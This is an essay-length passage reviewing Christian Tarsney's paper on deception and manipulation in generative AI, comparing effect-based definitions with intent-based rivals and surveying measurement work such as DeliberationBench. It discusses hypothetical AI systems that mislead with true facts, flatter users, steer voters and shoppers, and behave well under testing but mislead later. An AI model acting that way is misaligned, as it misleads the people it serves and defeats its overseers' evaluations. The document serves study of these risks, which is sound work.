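# Christian Tarsney on Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI

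## What does Tarsney count as deception and manipulation by AI, and why ask more of AI than of people?

In the paper *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that people should hold AI-generated language to stricter standards than they apply to each other. His new definitions of deception and manipulation depend on how a statement affects the person who reads or hears it (the addressee), not on the speaker's intentions. He writes mainly about large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

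Tarsney works mostly on ethics and on decisions under uncertainty, and joined the University of Toronto in August 2025. He posted the preprint, *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), while at the University of Texas at Austin. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025, in a special issue on AI safety (volume 182, issue 7, pages 1865–1887). Quotations below come from the preprint. The abstract of the published version (Tarsney 2025) is almost the same, but omits the preprint's closing claim that AI systems without goals of their own can help protect people from more powerful systems that have them.

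### Why the traditional definition fits AI badly

Philosophers have usually treated deception as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Someone who tries to deceive but is not believed has therefore not deceived anyone.

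The traditional definition covers much more than lies, because it doesn't require a false statement. The encyclopedia treats Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" as true but meant to suggest that there had never been one, and a true statement used this way can deceive. The definition is awkward to apply to AI because it depends on the speaker's state of mind.

Some philosophers reject the requirement of intent even for people. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some would say Steffi has accidentally deceived him. Others keep "deceive" for intentional cases and say she misled him. Philosophers also disagree about what a deceiver must believe. Suppose a man convinces a woman that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. If the bridge is dangerous,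 he seems to have deceived her, even though he never believed it was dangerous. Philosophers have loosened the definition to cover this case, but the looser version still requires intent.

Tarsney calls it "highly controversial" whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions at all, and work from 2026 has not settled the question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of LLMs for 16 different judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, this number predicted them well, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means the predictions rank every pair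 of answers correctly. They conclude that such models are usefully described as holding beliefs.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reviewed the wider debate and found no strong evidence that LLMs have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Both conclusions can be right, because a description can predict behaviour well without showing what is inside the system. Attributing beliefs to a language model is also difficult in practice. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), those beliefs shift with context far more than those of a person or an animal, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

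Even a fully successful method for identifying an LLM's beliefs would not be enough to apply the traditional definition, which also involves intention. Smolin and Wilder estimate degrees of belief, and in much of their test they supplied the goal themselves, for example as the odds of a bet. Tarsney had already suggested in a footnote that researchers might agree within a few years on how to find out what an LLM "really believes", but that attributing desires and intentions looked significantly harder.

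Sometimes a human's intent to deceive is enough, as when a scammer uses an LLM to write phishing emails. In other cases there may be no human with that intent. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on five disputes over false AI statements, describes a case from 2023 in which a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the output and partly because Walters could not show negligence. Nobody seems to have wanted anyone to believe the accusation.

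Courts are still deciding such cases. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses what he calls a "sensational" theory in that suit for proving actual malice. In American libel law, actual malice means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A plaintiff who has to prove it must therefore identify someone who had that state of mind.

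Tarsney does not think that slander alone requires a new theory, since one might hold an LLM's creators responsible for it, perhaps with an exception when disclaimers are prominent enough. His harder example is a political campaign that has an LLM write and send individual text messages to voters. Some of the messages may mislead without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it. He also thinks that focusing on the system's mental states, even if someone could know them, would miss the practical point, because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

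### The argument for stricter standards

Removing intent from the definition of deception changes only what counts as deception, so Tarsney argues separately that AI should meet a higher standard than people do. That argument begins with how much mild deception people tolerate.

Neither law nor ordinary morality does much about some kinds of misleading behaviour by people and companies, because it is hard to detect and punish and the damage is manageable. For example, a lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whatever she privately thinks. Politicians say they are confident of winning elections they expect to lose. A car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a different award from a more credible organisation.

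Tarsney gives two reasons why this kind of talk is manageable between people. First, people expect it from one another and understand human psychology well enough, intuitively, to adjust for it. For example, they don't take a car advertisement for an impartial survey of car safety. Second, people are roughly equal in intelligence and verbal skill, which limits how far one person can exploit another by subtle means. He points out that it is much easier to cheat someone out of their life savings with outright falsehoods than with carefully selected truths.

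AI may remove both protections, partly by increasing the volume of persuasion. One organisation can use LLMs to produce personalised marketing for millions of people, hold conversations with them, and fill the internet with product reviews, news articles and opinion essays. This could shift collective behaviour without breaking existing rules against false advertising. Tarsney sees no guarantee that competing persuaders would cancel each other out, as rival advertisers partly do, while capabilities are advancing so fast. A party that got a cutting-edge system a few months before its opponents might gain a significant advantage in an election.

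Another reason to ask more of AI is that it may become much better at persuasion than people are. People's roughly equal skill limits how much they can subtly deceive one another. Without that limit, an AI system could mislead people very effectively while meeting every ordinary standard of honesty.

The last change is in trust. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily manipulate him into driving past particular billboards or restaurants. The app could do this without telling him anything false, because its directions would still take him to his destination. He expects people to rely on AI assistants in a similar way for a very wide range of tasks.

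The strength of this argument depends on facts about persuasion that Tarsney mostly states as possibilities, saying that AI systems "may be able to" do these things. People may also learn to discount AI-generated talk, as they learned to discount advertising. Tarsney replies later in the paper that deceptive AI speech could do significant harm before people become suitably sceptical. If so, the case for strict standards is strongest while the technology is changing quickly, and it is less clear whether they should be permanent.

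There is also an argument from enforcement, which Tarsney takes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Few people could live up to this. It would rule out white lies, as well as any statement that experts think is probably false. But Evans and colleagues gave several reasons why the same standard might cost less when applied to AI:

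- AI systems could plausibly come to meet higher standards than people can, and developers might even build systems that could not lie when told to.
- Evaluators could test a system before its release, record everything it says afterwards and automate much of the checking. Doing this to a human being would take constant surveillance.
- A human right to lie has some claim to protection, for the sake of privacy and free speech. An AI system's right to lie has less, and harsh penalties may be more acceptable.

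They also thought AI would need stricter standards because familiar checks on lying would weaken. An AI system might not care about its reputation, and a person who wants to lie on a massive scale would no longer need human accomplices, any of whom might blow the whistle.

The point about rights also applies to Tarsney's standard, but the promise of easy checking does not. Evans and colleagues deliberately chose a rule about what a system says because they considered tracing the effects of statements difficult and resource-intensive, and Tarsney's definitions depend on those effects. His standard would be easy to check only if someone found an easy way to measure or predict how statements change people's minds.

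### The two definitions

Tarsney wants definitions that avoid claims about the minds of machines, cover misleading truths, and don't rely on a regulator's or developer's opinion of what is true or good. A politician misleads with a truth, for example, by saying that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's taxes.

The second requirement is less obvious. Suppose one said that speech is deceptive when it leads people away from what the evidence supports. An AI system could then conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines, in order to bring people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and would not count as deceptive. Tarsney thinks that most of us would call this deception, however kindly meant. He takes no position on paternalism in general, but he doesn't want AI systems to practise it on people, since in effect they would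 be promoting the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. He therefore measures a statement against the addressee's own informed judgement:

- A statement is **deceptive** with respect to a question Q if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about Q further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- It counts as **manipulative** with respect to a choice C if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour in C further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

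Tarsney calls anything deceptive or manipulative "misleading." A "statement" is linguistic output of any length, so the definitions can apply to a whole conversation as well as a sentence.

Both definitions are relative to a particular question or choice. The car advertisement above, for example, gives people an accurate belief about whether the car won an award, but may well deceive them about whether it is safer than its competitor.

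The words "tends to" also matter, because they make deception depend on an output's usual effect rather than its effect on one reader. In the Walters case, the journalist did not believe ChatGPT's summary, so on the traditional definition no deception took place. On Tarsney's definition, the summary could still be deceptive if output of this kind tends to mislead readers.

### Semi-ideal conditions, and what it means to endorse something

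A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice when she has been presented with all the available information relevant to it and has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Most such information is recorded as text, images, audio or video.

Philosophers often appeal to what people would think under fully ideal conditions. Tarsney's conditions fall short of these in four ways:

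1. The person has only the publicly available information, and some relevant facts may not be public.
2. She has been *presented* with this information. She may fail to draw the right conclusion from it, and so may not know what it shows.
3. Nothing guarantees that she deliberates rationally, or even well.
4. Her time and other resources are limited.

These concessions are deliberate. Nobody can find out what a perfectly rational and fully informed version of a person would believe, and anyone who claimed to know would probably be inserting their own views. But one can give a real person evidence and a few free days to study it, then see what she concludes. Tarsney accepts that "all available information" has to mean a reasonable approximation in practice, because the relevant public record on many questions is more than anyone could read.

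The definition uses the word "endorse" because simply comparing the addressee's beliefs and choices with those she would have under semi-ideal conditions can misclassify good advice. An earlier version of the paper made a comparison of this kind. But a person in semi-ideal conditions is sometimes in a very different position from her actual self. Suppose someone is about to sign a mortgage without having read the terms, and a chatbot advises her to wait and read them. Under semi-ideal conditions, she would already have seen the terms and would have no reason to wait. The advice therefore moves her away from what she would do in those conditions, so the simpler definition would count it as manipulative even though it is sensible.

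Tarsney's solution is to treat the better-informed self as an adviser. A person in the semi-ideal position endorses a belief or choice, in his sense, if she judges it "rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances". The informed borrower would tell her actual self to read the terms first. Tarsney notes that what a person would endorse from that position usually matches what she would believe or do in it. The distinction matters mainly when the right thing to do depends on how little she currently knows.

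### How far is "further"?

When a question has two possible answers, deception can be defined using a person's credence in one of them, which is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. Suppose her credence is lower than the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A statement is then deceptive if it tends to lower her credence, or to raise it so far past the endorsed value that she ends up further from that value than she started.

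To take an example that is not Tarsney's, suppose a homeowner has a credence of 0.3 that a heat pump would pay for itself within ten years. With all the public evidence and enough time, she would reach and endorse a credence of 0.6. If she reads an AI-generated post about a neighbour's pump that broke down in its first winter, and her credence falls to 0.2, the post is deceptive whether or not the story is true. Suppose instead that a sales chatbot tells her, truthfully, that all the customers quoted on the company's website recovered their costs in under ten years, and her credence jumps from 0.3 to 0.95. This is also deceptive, because her credence is now 0.35 away from 0.6, further than the 0.30 it was before.

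Other cases depend on how one measures distance. For the general case Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With an endorsed credence *q* and an actual credence *c*, the divergence from the endorsed credence is

*q* ln(*q*/*c*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*)).

Before anyone speaks to the homeowner, this is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Suppose the chatbot's statement had raised her credence to 0.88.

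| Credence | Plain distance from 0.6 | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before any statement) | 0.30 | 0.19 | starting point |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | deceptive |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.56 | deceptive |
| 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 | depends on the measure |

Measured by plain distance, moving to 0.88 brings her slightly nearer to the credence she would endorse, so the statement is not deceptive. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the move takes her further away, so the statement is deceptive. The measures disagree because the divergence penalises misplaced near-certainty heavily, growing without limit as her credence approaches 1, while the plain distance can never exceed 0.4.

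In this example the disagreement affects only statements that leave her between about 0.85 and 0.90, so its importance is easy to exaggerate. But anyone turning the definition into a test would have to choose a measure, and the idea of informed endorsement doesn't seem to determine which one.

### Misleading someone about what to do

Distance is harder to define for choices, since there is no obvious way to measure how far buying one printer is from buying another. Tarsney instead ranks the options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the addressee choose an option that, from the semi-ideal position, she would regard as worse for her actual circumstances than the one she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened.

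Suppose a shopper who prints ten pages a month is about to buy a basic printer for £60. An LLM shopping assistant tells her, truthfully, that a £180 model has won a design award, and she buys that one instead. If she had seen the reviews and the price of ink, and had time to think, she would have judged the expensive printer a worse purchase for her needs. The assistant's statement was therefore manipulative, assuming it tends to have this effect. It would not have been manipulative if she would have judged the expensive printer better than the basic one, even if a third printer would have suited her better than either.

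The test gives only a ranking, so it can't determine whether steering her to the wrong printer is a trivial manipulation or a serious one. It also doesn't require her to believe anything false. Suppose the assistant had said only that the offer would end in ten minutes, which was true, and she had bought the expensive printer in a hurry. The statement would still have been manipulative, even though her beliefs about both printers and the deadline might have been accurate.

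## Does the definition pick out the right cases?

Tarsney requires a definition of deception and manipulation to cover true statements that mislead, avoid claims about the speaker's mind, and leave out outsiders' opinions of what is true or good. Each requirement excludes definitions that other researchers had already proposed, and each has a drawback.

### Misleading with the truth

Tarsney uses two cases to show that a speaker can mislead without making a false statement. In one, a news channel reports one crime after another by members of a certain group, suggesting that the group is unusually criminal without saying so. In the other, the oracle at Delphi tells King Croesus that he will destroy a great empire if he goes to war with the Persians. He goes to war, and the empire he destroys is his own. An AI system could mislead in the same way while obeying the rule against "negligent falsehoods"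 that Evans and colleagues proposed.

Evans and colleagues had an answer to this, which they call "truthfulness amplification". If a system reliably avoids negligent falsehoods, a user can question it about its own statements. She might ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether an impartial auditor would call the last answer misleading. This comes close to Tarsney's own standard, since a day of research is a more practical version of semi-ideal conditions.

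Tarsney considers the idea useful but insufficient. People who receive marketing or political messages often can't question the sender. A capable system might gain so much trust that users stop asking questions, or answer them misleadingly without outright falsehood. Some users will ask the wrong questions. Evans and colleagues do not claim that questioning would be enough, so the disagreement is mainly about people who don't ask. Tarsney seems right about them, because people who have been successfully misled see no reason to check.

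### Leaving out the speaker's mind

One argument for ignoring mental states is that they are hard to identify in an AI system. Evans and colleagues add another. If a rule penalises a system only for saying what it does not believe, and training also rewards a convenient falsehood, the system has an incentive to believe the falsehood and so avoid the penalty. They call this "strategic delusion".

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), keep mental states in the definition of deception. They use the looser version of the traditional definition, which requires intent but requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, a related short paper by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), uses formal models of how agents' decisions affect one another to define belief and intention by how an agent acts and chooses in them.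 This makes the two notions less mysterious, but one would still have to show that a particular chatbot has beliefs and intentions.

Other definitions depend less on the system's mental states. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs. Tarsney thinks it arguably still requires intentions, though Park and colleagues say readers need not take such language literally.

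In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. They include intent to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, but admit that researchers do not agree on what it takes to interpret a system as planning. Tarsney objects that a system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of incentives and still push people consistently in one direction. His own definition excludes flukes with the words "tends to", so it achieves much of what Carroll and colleagues wanted to achieve by including intent.

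### Who decides what people ought to believe?

Ward's and Park's definitions both require someone to judge which beliefs are false. So does the definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues adapted from research on animal signals. Under this definition, deception occurs when a signal is false and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal were true. The definition doesn't refer to mental states, but someone must decide what counts as an appropriate response and what it means for an AI system to benefit.

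Tarsney fears that such definitions would permit paternalism, as in his example of the concealed vaccine side effects. Similarly, if manipulation meant steering people towards harmful actions, a system could exaggerate how quickly exercise improves health, or how much happier donating to charity makes people, without counting as manipulative. Separating benevolent from malign deception would require controversial judgements about rationality and the good. He says paternalism is generally unnecessary where those judgements are not controversial.

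That last claim is doubtful. Experts largely agree that vaccines in general use are safe, but many other people do not, and a developer might be tempted to hide evidence in exactly this situation.

The definition also protects people from paternalism less than one might expect. In a case Tarsney does not discuss, a fitness chatbot shames a woman into running every morning without telling her anything false. If she read the evidence and thought it over, she would decide that she ought to exercise more. Since she would endorse the running, the chatbot has not manipulated her in Tarsney's sense. If it had exaggerated the benefits, it would have deceived her about them, but its influence on her choice would still not count as manipulation. Many people would call the shaming manipulative anyway, because it influences her through shame rather than evidence.

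### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Many writers define manipulation by how it works, most often by the fact that it is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The best argument for this view, which Carroll and colleagues take from Daniel Susser and his co-authors, is that hidden influence threatens autonomy, because people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of and may fail to resist it.

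Tarsney replies that people can be manipulated by an advertisement or political message even when they know it is manipulative. Examples from the philosophical literature support him. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a daughter who sees that her mother is making her feel guilty over a trifle, and gives in anyway. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points to subscriptions that are deliberately tiring to cancel, a trick that customers often notice. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, exposing it would end it, which would encourage regulators to train the victims instead of restraining the manipulators. Secrecy can still make manipulation harder to resist.

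Bypassing reason is another common criterion for manipulation. Kenton and colleagues include it in their definition, alongside pressure and faulty mental states. Tarsney objects that a very trustworthy adviser also bypasses deliberation, since people just take its advice. He adds that a system might use quick intuitions to lead someone to a wise choice. Klenk makes a similar point about testimony, which people often accept without conscious thought.

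The case for looking at the process is stronger, however. Cohen argues that deception gives a person's judgement false input, while manipulation interferes with how the judgement works. A company that makes its tranquillisers blue, because people associate blue with calm, says nothing false about them but still leads customers to think they are stronger. Tarsney would have to ask whether the customers end up with beliefs or purchases they would not endorse, while Cohen can object to the method directly.

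Robert Noggle's influential account also defines manipulation by what the manipulator does, which is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. The account fails two of Tarsney's requirements, because it depends on the manipulator's intention and because someone has to specify the norms for desires and emotions. Klenk rejects it for AI because it depends on intention. Website owners can run automatic tests that show visitors rival designs and keep the one that sells the most. That design may be manipulative even though nobody intended to trick anyone.

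Klenk instead proposes a test of indifference. Influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of showing people reasons does not explain its form. The test applies to machines if we ask what function an output serves. A video site's "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to help them see what is worth watching. The test is the strongest rival to Tarsney's definition of manipulation because it requires no claims about minds and no outside view of which choices are good. It also classifies the shaming chatbot more naturally than Tarsney's definition does.

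But Klenk admits that his definition needs a fuller account of what it means to reveal reasons, and that it might make all generative AI manipulative by default. Unlike Tarsney's definition, it would also miss a system that sincerely aims to inform voters but still leads them to choices they would reject on reflection.

### Is an honest mistake deception?

Thormann argues that definitions like Tarsney's, by ignoring the speaker's mind, also fail to separate deception from error. The argument appears in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 draft whose conference abstract is under the name Berger.

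Thormann's first example is about two people. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John it is Tuesday when it is Monday. When he laughs at her, she shows him the phone and convinces him. Her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's test because it moved John away from what he would believe with the relevant information, even though she only made a mistake.

The AI version concerns a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, although people in several internet forums say it does. An LLM trained on those forums represents the emoji as real, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the LLM says it exists and links to a forum post as evidence, and the user is convinced. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, because the user would not endorse the belief under semi-ideal conditions. Thormann thinks it is wrong to call this strategic deception,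 since the LLM is answering in line with its internal representation of the facts.

The same problem arises with hallucinations, which are incidental falsehoods, and with sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. An LLM may flatter people merely because raters penalised disagreement during training. Thormann compares this to an opossum playing dead, a fixed response that fools others without the opossum aiming to give them a particular belief.

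Thormann's own definition replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which have the function of working together to guide behaviour. Even a thermostat has them, because its temperature reading and its target setting combine flexibly to turn the heating on or off. A system strategically deceives someone if it meets three conditions:

1. Its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from believing the truth.
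2. The system g-believes that the claim is false.
3. The behaviour results from a g-desire that she believe the claim, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will make her believe it.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, takes a position between the two. Dung holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals, and compares such systems on five dimensions: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and awareness of their situation. According to Thormann, Dung ascribes goals to a system whenever doing so helps explain or predict its behaviour, so the seahorse answer could still count as deception if convincing users served a goal of pleasing them.

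The table applies the three definitions to single outputs, assuming that each output does tend to mislead.

| Output | Tarsney | Dung | Thormann |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error that the LLM represents as true | deceptive | only if the false belief serves the system's goals | not strategic deception |
| Flattery by trained reflex | deceptive | only if the false belief serves the system's goals | not strategic deception |
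| True facts chosen to create a belief the LLM represents as false | deceptive | deceptive, if this serves its goals | strategic deception |
| True facts that mislead by accident | deceptive | not deceptive | not strategic deception |

Thormann concedes that Tarsney defines deceptive *statements* rather than deception in general, but objects that his definition does not easily extend to strategic deception, which Thormann considers the more dangerous kind. A system with the right g-beliefs can track what a listener already thinks and adapt to it, while one without them is probably limited to reflexes and scattered errors.

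Tarsney had already written that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever is "going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but argues that strategic deception is a better sign of that danger, with fewer false alarms. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, finds Park's definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a model produced an output. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, though nothing in it favours misleading anyone.

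This objection has some force against Tarsney's choice of word, since "deceptive" suggests blame and "misleading" would suit the seahorse answer better. But Tarsney says he is willing to include behaviour that people would not ordinarily call deceptive in a human. He wants a standard for AI output, and a false answer about a medicine can do the same harm whether or not the system represents it as true.

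Thormann's paper also contains a good reason not to make strategic deception the only standard. It suggests that training a chatbot to satisfy users could give it the systematically false g-belief that every user's idea is genius. The chatbot's flattery would then be sincere and could not meet the second condition, however many people it misled. This is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned about.

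Internal states matter more for predicting what a system will do next. Tarsney grants in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in more circumstances than one that does not. A system could also behave well under testing and mislead people later. Thormann therefore wants researchers to look inside models for representations of how an answer will affect the user's beliefs, and to test whether disrupting those representations makes the model worse at deceiving. Thormann acknowledges that there is still insufficient evidence that current LLMs have states with the right causal role.

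### Is a better-informed self a good judge?

The remaining difficulties concern the standard itself, what the addressee would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney does not discuss the next three.

Suppose a herbal pill does nothing to prevent colds, but a man is 90% confident that it works. He would be just as confident after reading everything public about it, because he trusts testimonials more than clinical trials. A chatbot tells him, correctly, that large trials found no effect, and his confidence falls to 50%. The chatbot's statement is true and helpful, but it is deceptive under Tarsney's definition because it moved him away from the belief he would endorse after reading everything.

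This can't happen very often, because the trial results are public and he would see them under semi-ideal conditions. It happens only if the results would persuade him on their own but the testimonials outweigh them. A large amount of weak evidence can do that, though, and a company could add to it by filling the internet with AI-written testimonials. It would then be changing the standard by which people judge its own statements. Tarsney could avoid this result by requiring the man to reason well, but then someone else would have to decide what good reasoning is.

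The definition can also be too lenient. A homeowner's credence that a heat pump would pay for itself is 0.3, but she would endorse 0.6. A sales chatbot tells her that her neighbours recovered their costs, without mentioning that they had a subsidy that has since ended. Her credence rises to 0.4. Under the definition, the half-truth may deceive her about subsidies, but not about whether the pump would pay for itself, because her credence is now closer to 0.6. Tarsney compares her credence with what it would have been if the chatbot had said nothing, but one might expect more than a slight improvement on that from an assistant people trust.

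Whether a statement counts as misleading also depends on the question being asked. A leaflet that truthfully reports that a vaccine can cause a rare heart inflammation might give a reader a better idea of the side effects but a worse idea of whether the vaccine is safer than the disease. Tarsney's definition can be applied to each question separately, but not to the leaflet as a whole. Almost any informative statement will mislead someone about something, so a regulator would have to decide which questions matter. That requires some of the outside judgement that Tarsney wanted to avoid.

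The idea of consulting an improved version of oneself comes from ideal-advisor theories in metaethics, which say that a person has reason to do what such a version of her would advise. Tarsney cites Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) for the point that the improved self should advise and not simply serve as a model to copy. Smith's example is a squash player so angry after a defeat that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over he might lose control, so the rational version would advise him to stay away.

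Critics of these theories doubt that the advisor is a good judge. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person could not properly know and compare all the lives open to her. Someone who has sampled every kind of life cannot also know what it is like to live one of them without knowing the others. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that full information might change a person so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept the informed self's authority.

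Both arguments are aimed at advisors who know everything. Tarsney's advisor has only read the public record for a limited time, so she is still much the same person. She seems a perfectly good judge of printer purchases. She is less reliable on whether to have a child or leave a religion, because written records convey little of what either would be like, and long study might change what she cares about. Her reliability on political questions probably falls somewhere in between.

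She may also reason badly, which Smith's advisor does not, so her verdict can't establish what is true or what is good for her. Tarsney needs only the more modest claim that her own informed judgement is a better standard for AI influence than the opinions of the system's developers or regulators. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments do little to weaken that claim. The man with the herbal pill is a harder case, because the developer would be right about the pill and the man would be wrong.

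## Can misleading influence be measured, and does truth have an advantage?

Tarsney's definitions compare a statement's effect with what the addressee would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so an experiment could in principle show whether an AI system misleads people. Researchers would need to find out three things:

1. what people believe or choose before they hear from the system
2. what they believe or choose afterwards
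3. what they endorse after seeing the relevant public information and having time to think, or in the nearest approximation that researchers can arrange.

To assess a whole system, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for many people, questions and choices. If they were worried about misuse, they could focus on prompts that encourage deception, or that ask for persuasion without discouraging deception. Evaluators could then publish trustworthiness scores, developers could train models to mislead less, and regulators could ban the most misleading ones.

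Tarsney calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He thinks testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. Companies and political campaigns are also likely to use fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model given extra training for a particular purpose. These are cheap to make, and a variant may mislead people even if the original model does not, so evaluators would have to test each one.

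Most of those hours would probably go on deliberation, since people have to read and think. But the views people reach by deliberating don't depend on which AI system is being tested, so researchers could collect them once and reuse them for many systems. One group would then deliberate while another talked to the AI, so researchers could compare only the groups, not each person's views under both conditions. If the same people did both, what the AI told them might influence their later deliberation.

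### The closest existing test

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reused earlier deliberation in this way, though it does not cite Tarsney. Its standard comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens on policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then poll them again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had more time and information.

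Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls run between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 people in the US and recorded their views on some of the proposals. Each person had a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters of them discussed the proposals, while a control group talked about travel. Everyone then gave their views again.

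People who discussed the proposals tended to change their views in the same direction as the participants in the earlier polls. This tendency was statistically significant for the proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such tendency (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that discussing the proposals caused it. The six models influenced people in very similar ways.

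The results on the spread of opinion are less reassuring. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation of people's views rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the earlier polls it had fallen by 0.13. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the AI conversations did not. Sycophancy might explain this, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test it. The increase in spread also did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

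DeliberationBench differs from Tarsney's test mainly in comparing the average views of different people. Suppose half of a group starts at 3 out of 10 on a proposal and the other half at 7. Deliberation would bring the first half up to 5 and leave the second at 7, raising the average from 5 to 6. If a chatbot instead pushes the first half down to 2 and the second up to 10, the average also rises to 6. The chatbot therefore matches the poll, even though it has moved everyone away from the views they would have reached by deliberating.

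Nothing so extreme seems to have happened here. Hewitt and colleagues found that the association with the polls held within political parties and among people with similar starting views. But their measure can't show whether the AI misled any particular person.

The polls are also an imperfect substitute for semi-ideal conditions. Participants read expert-selected briefings, which contained much less than all the public information, and heard one another's opinions. The results can go out of date too. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

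On the other hand, the test took fairly little time. Conversations about the proposals averaged ten minutes, or roughly 500 hours in total for all six models. They could be this short because other people had already done the deliberating. Even so, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, say there is too little capacity to test every new model on people. They plan to use simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result.

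They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. It might also inform people better than a poll does, in which case training it to match the poll would penalise it for doing well. They treat a near-zero or negative correlation as a warning, but don't claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal.

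The encouraging result also applies only to ordinary discussion. Hewitt and colleagues asked the models to be discussion partners, whereas Tarsney was especially concerned about models instructed to persuade.

### Tactics, hidden goals and attempts

Other researchers have studied models with such instructions, but without finding out what people would endorse after deliberating. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation by its process, as influencing people's decisions by circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason.

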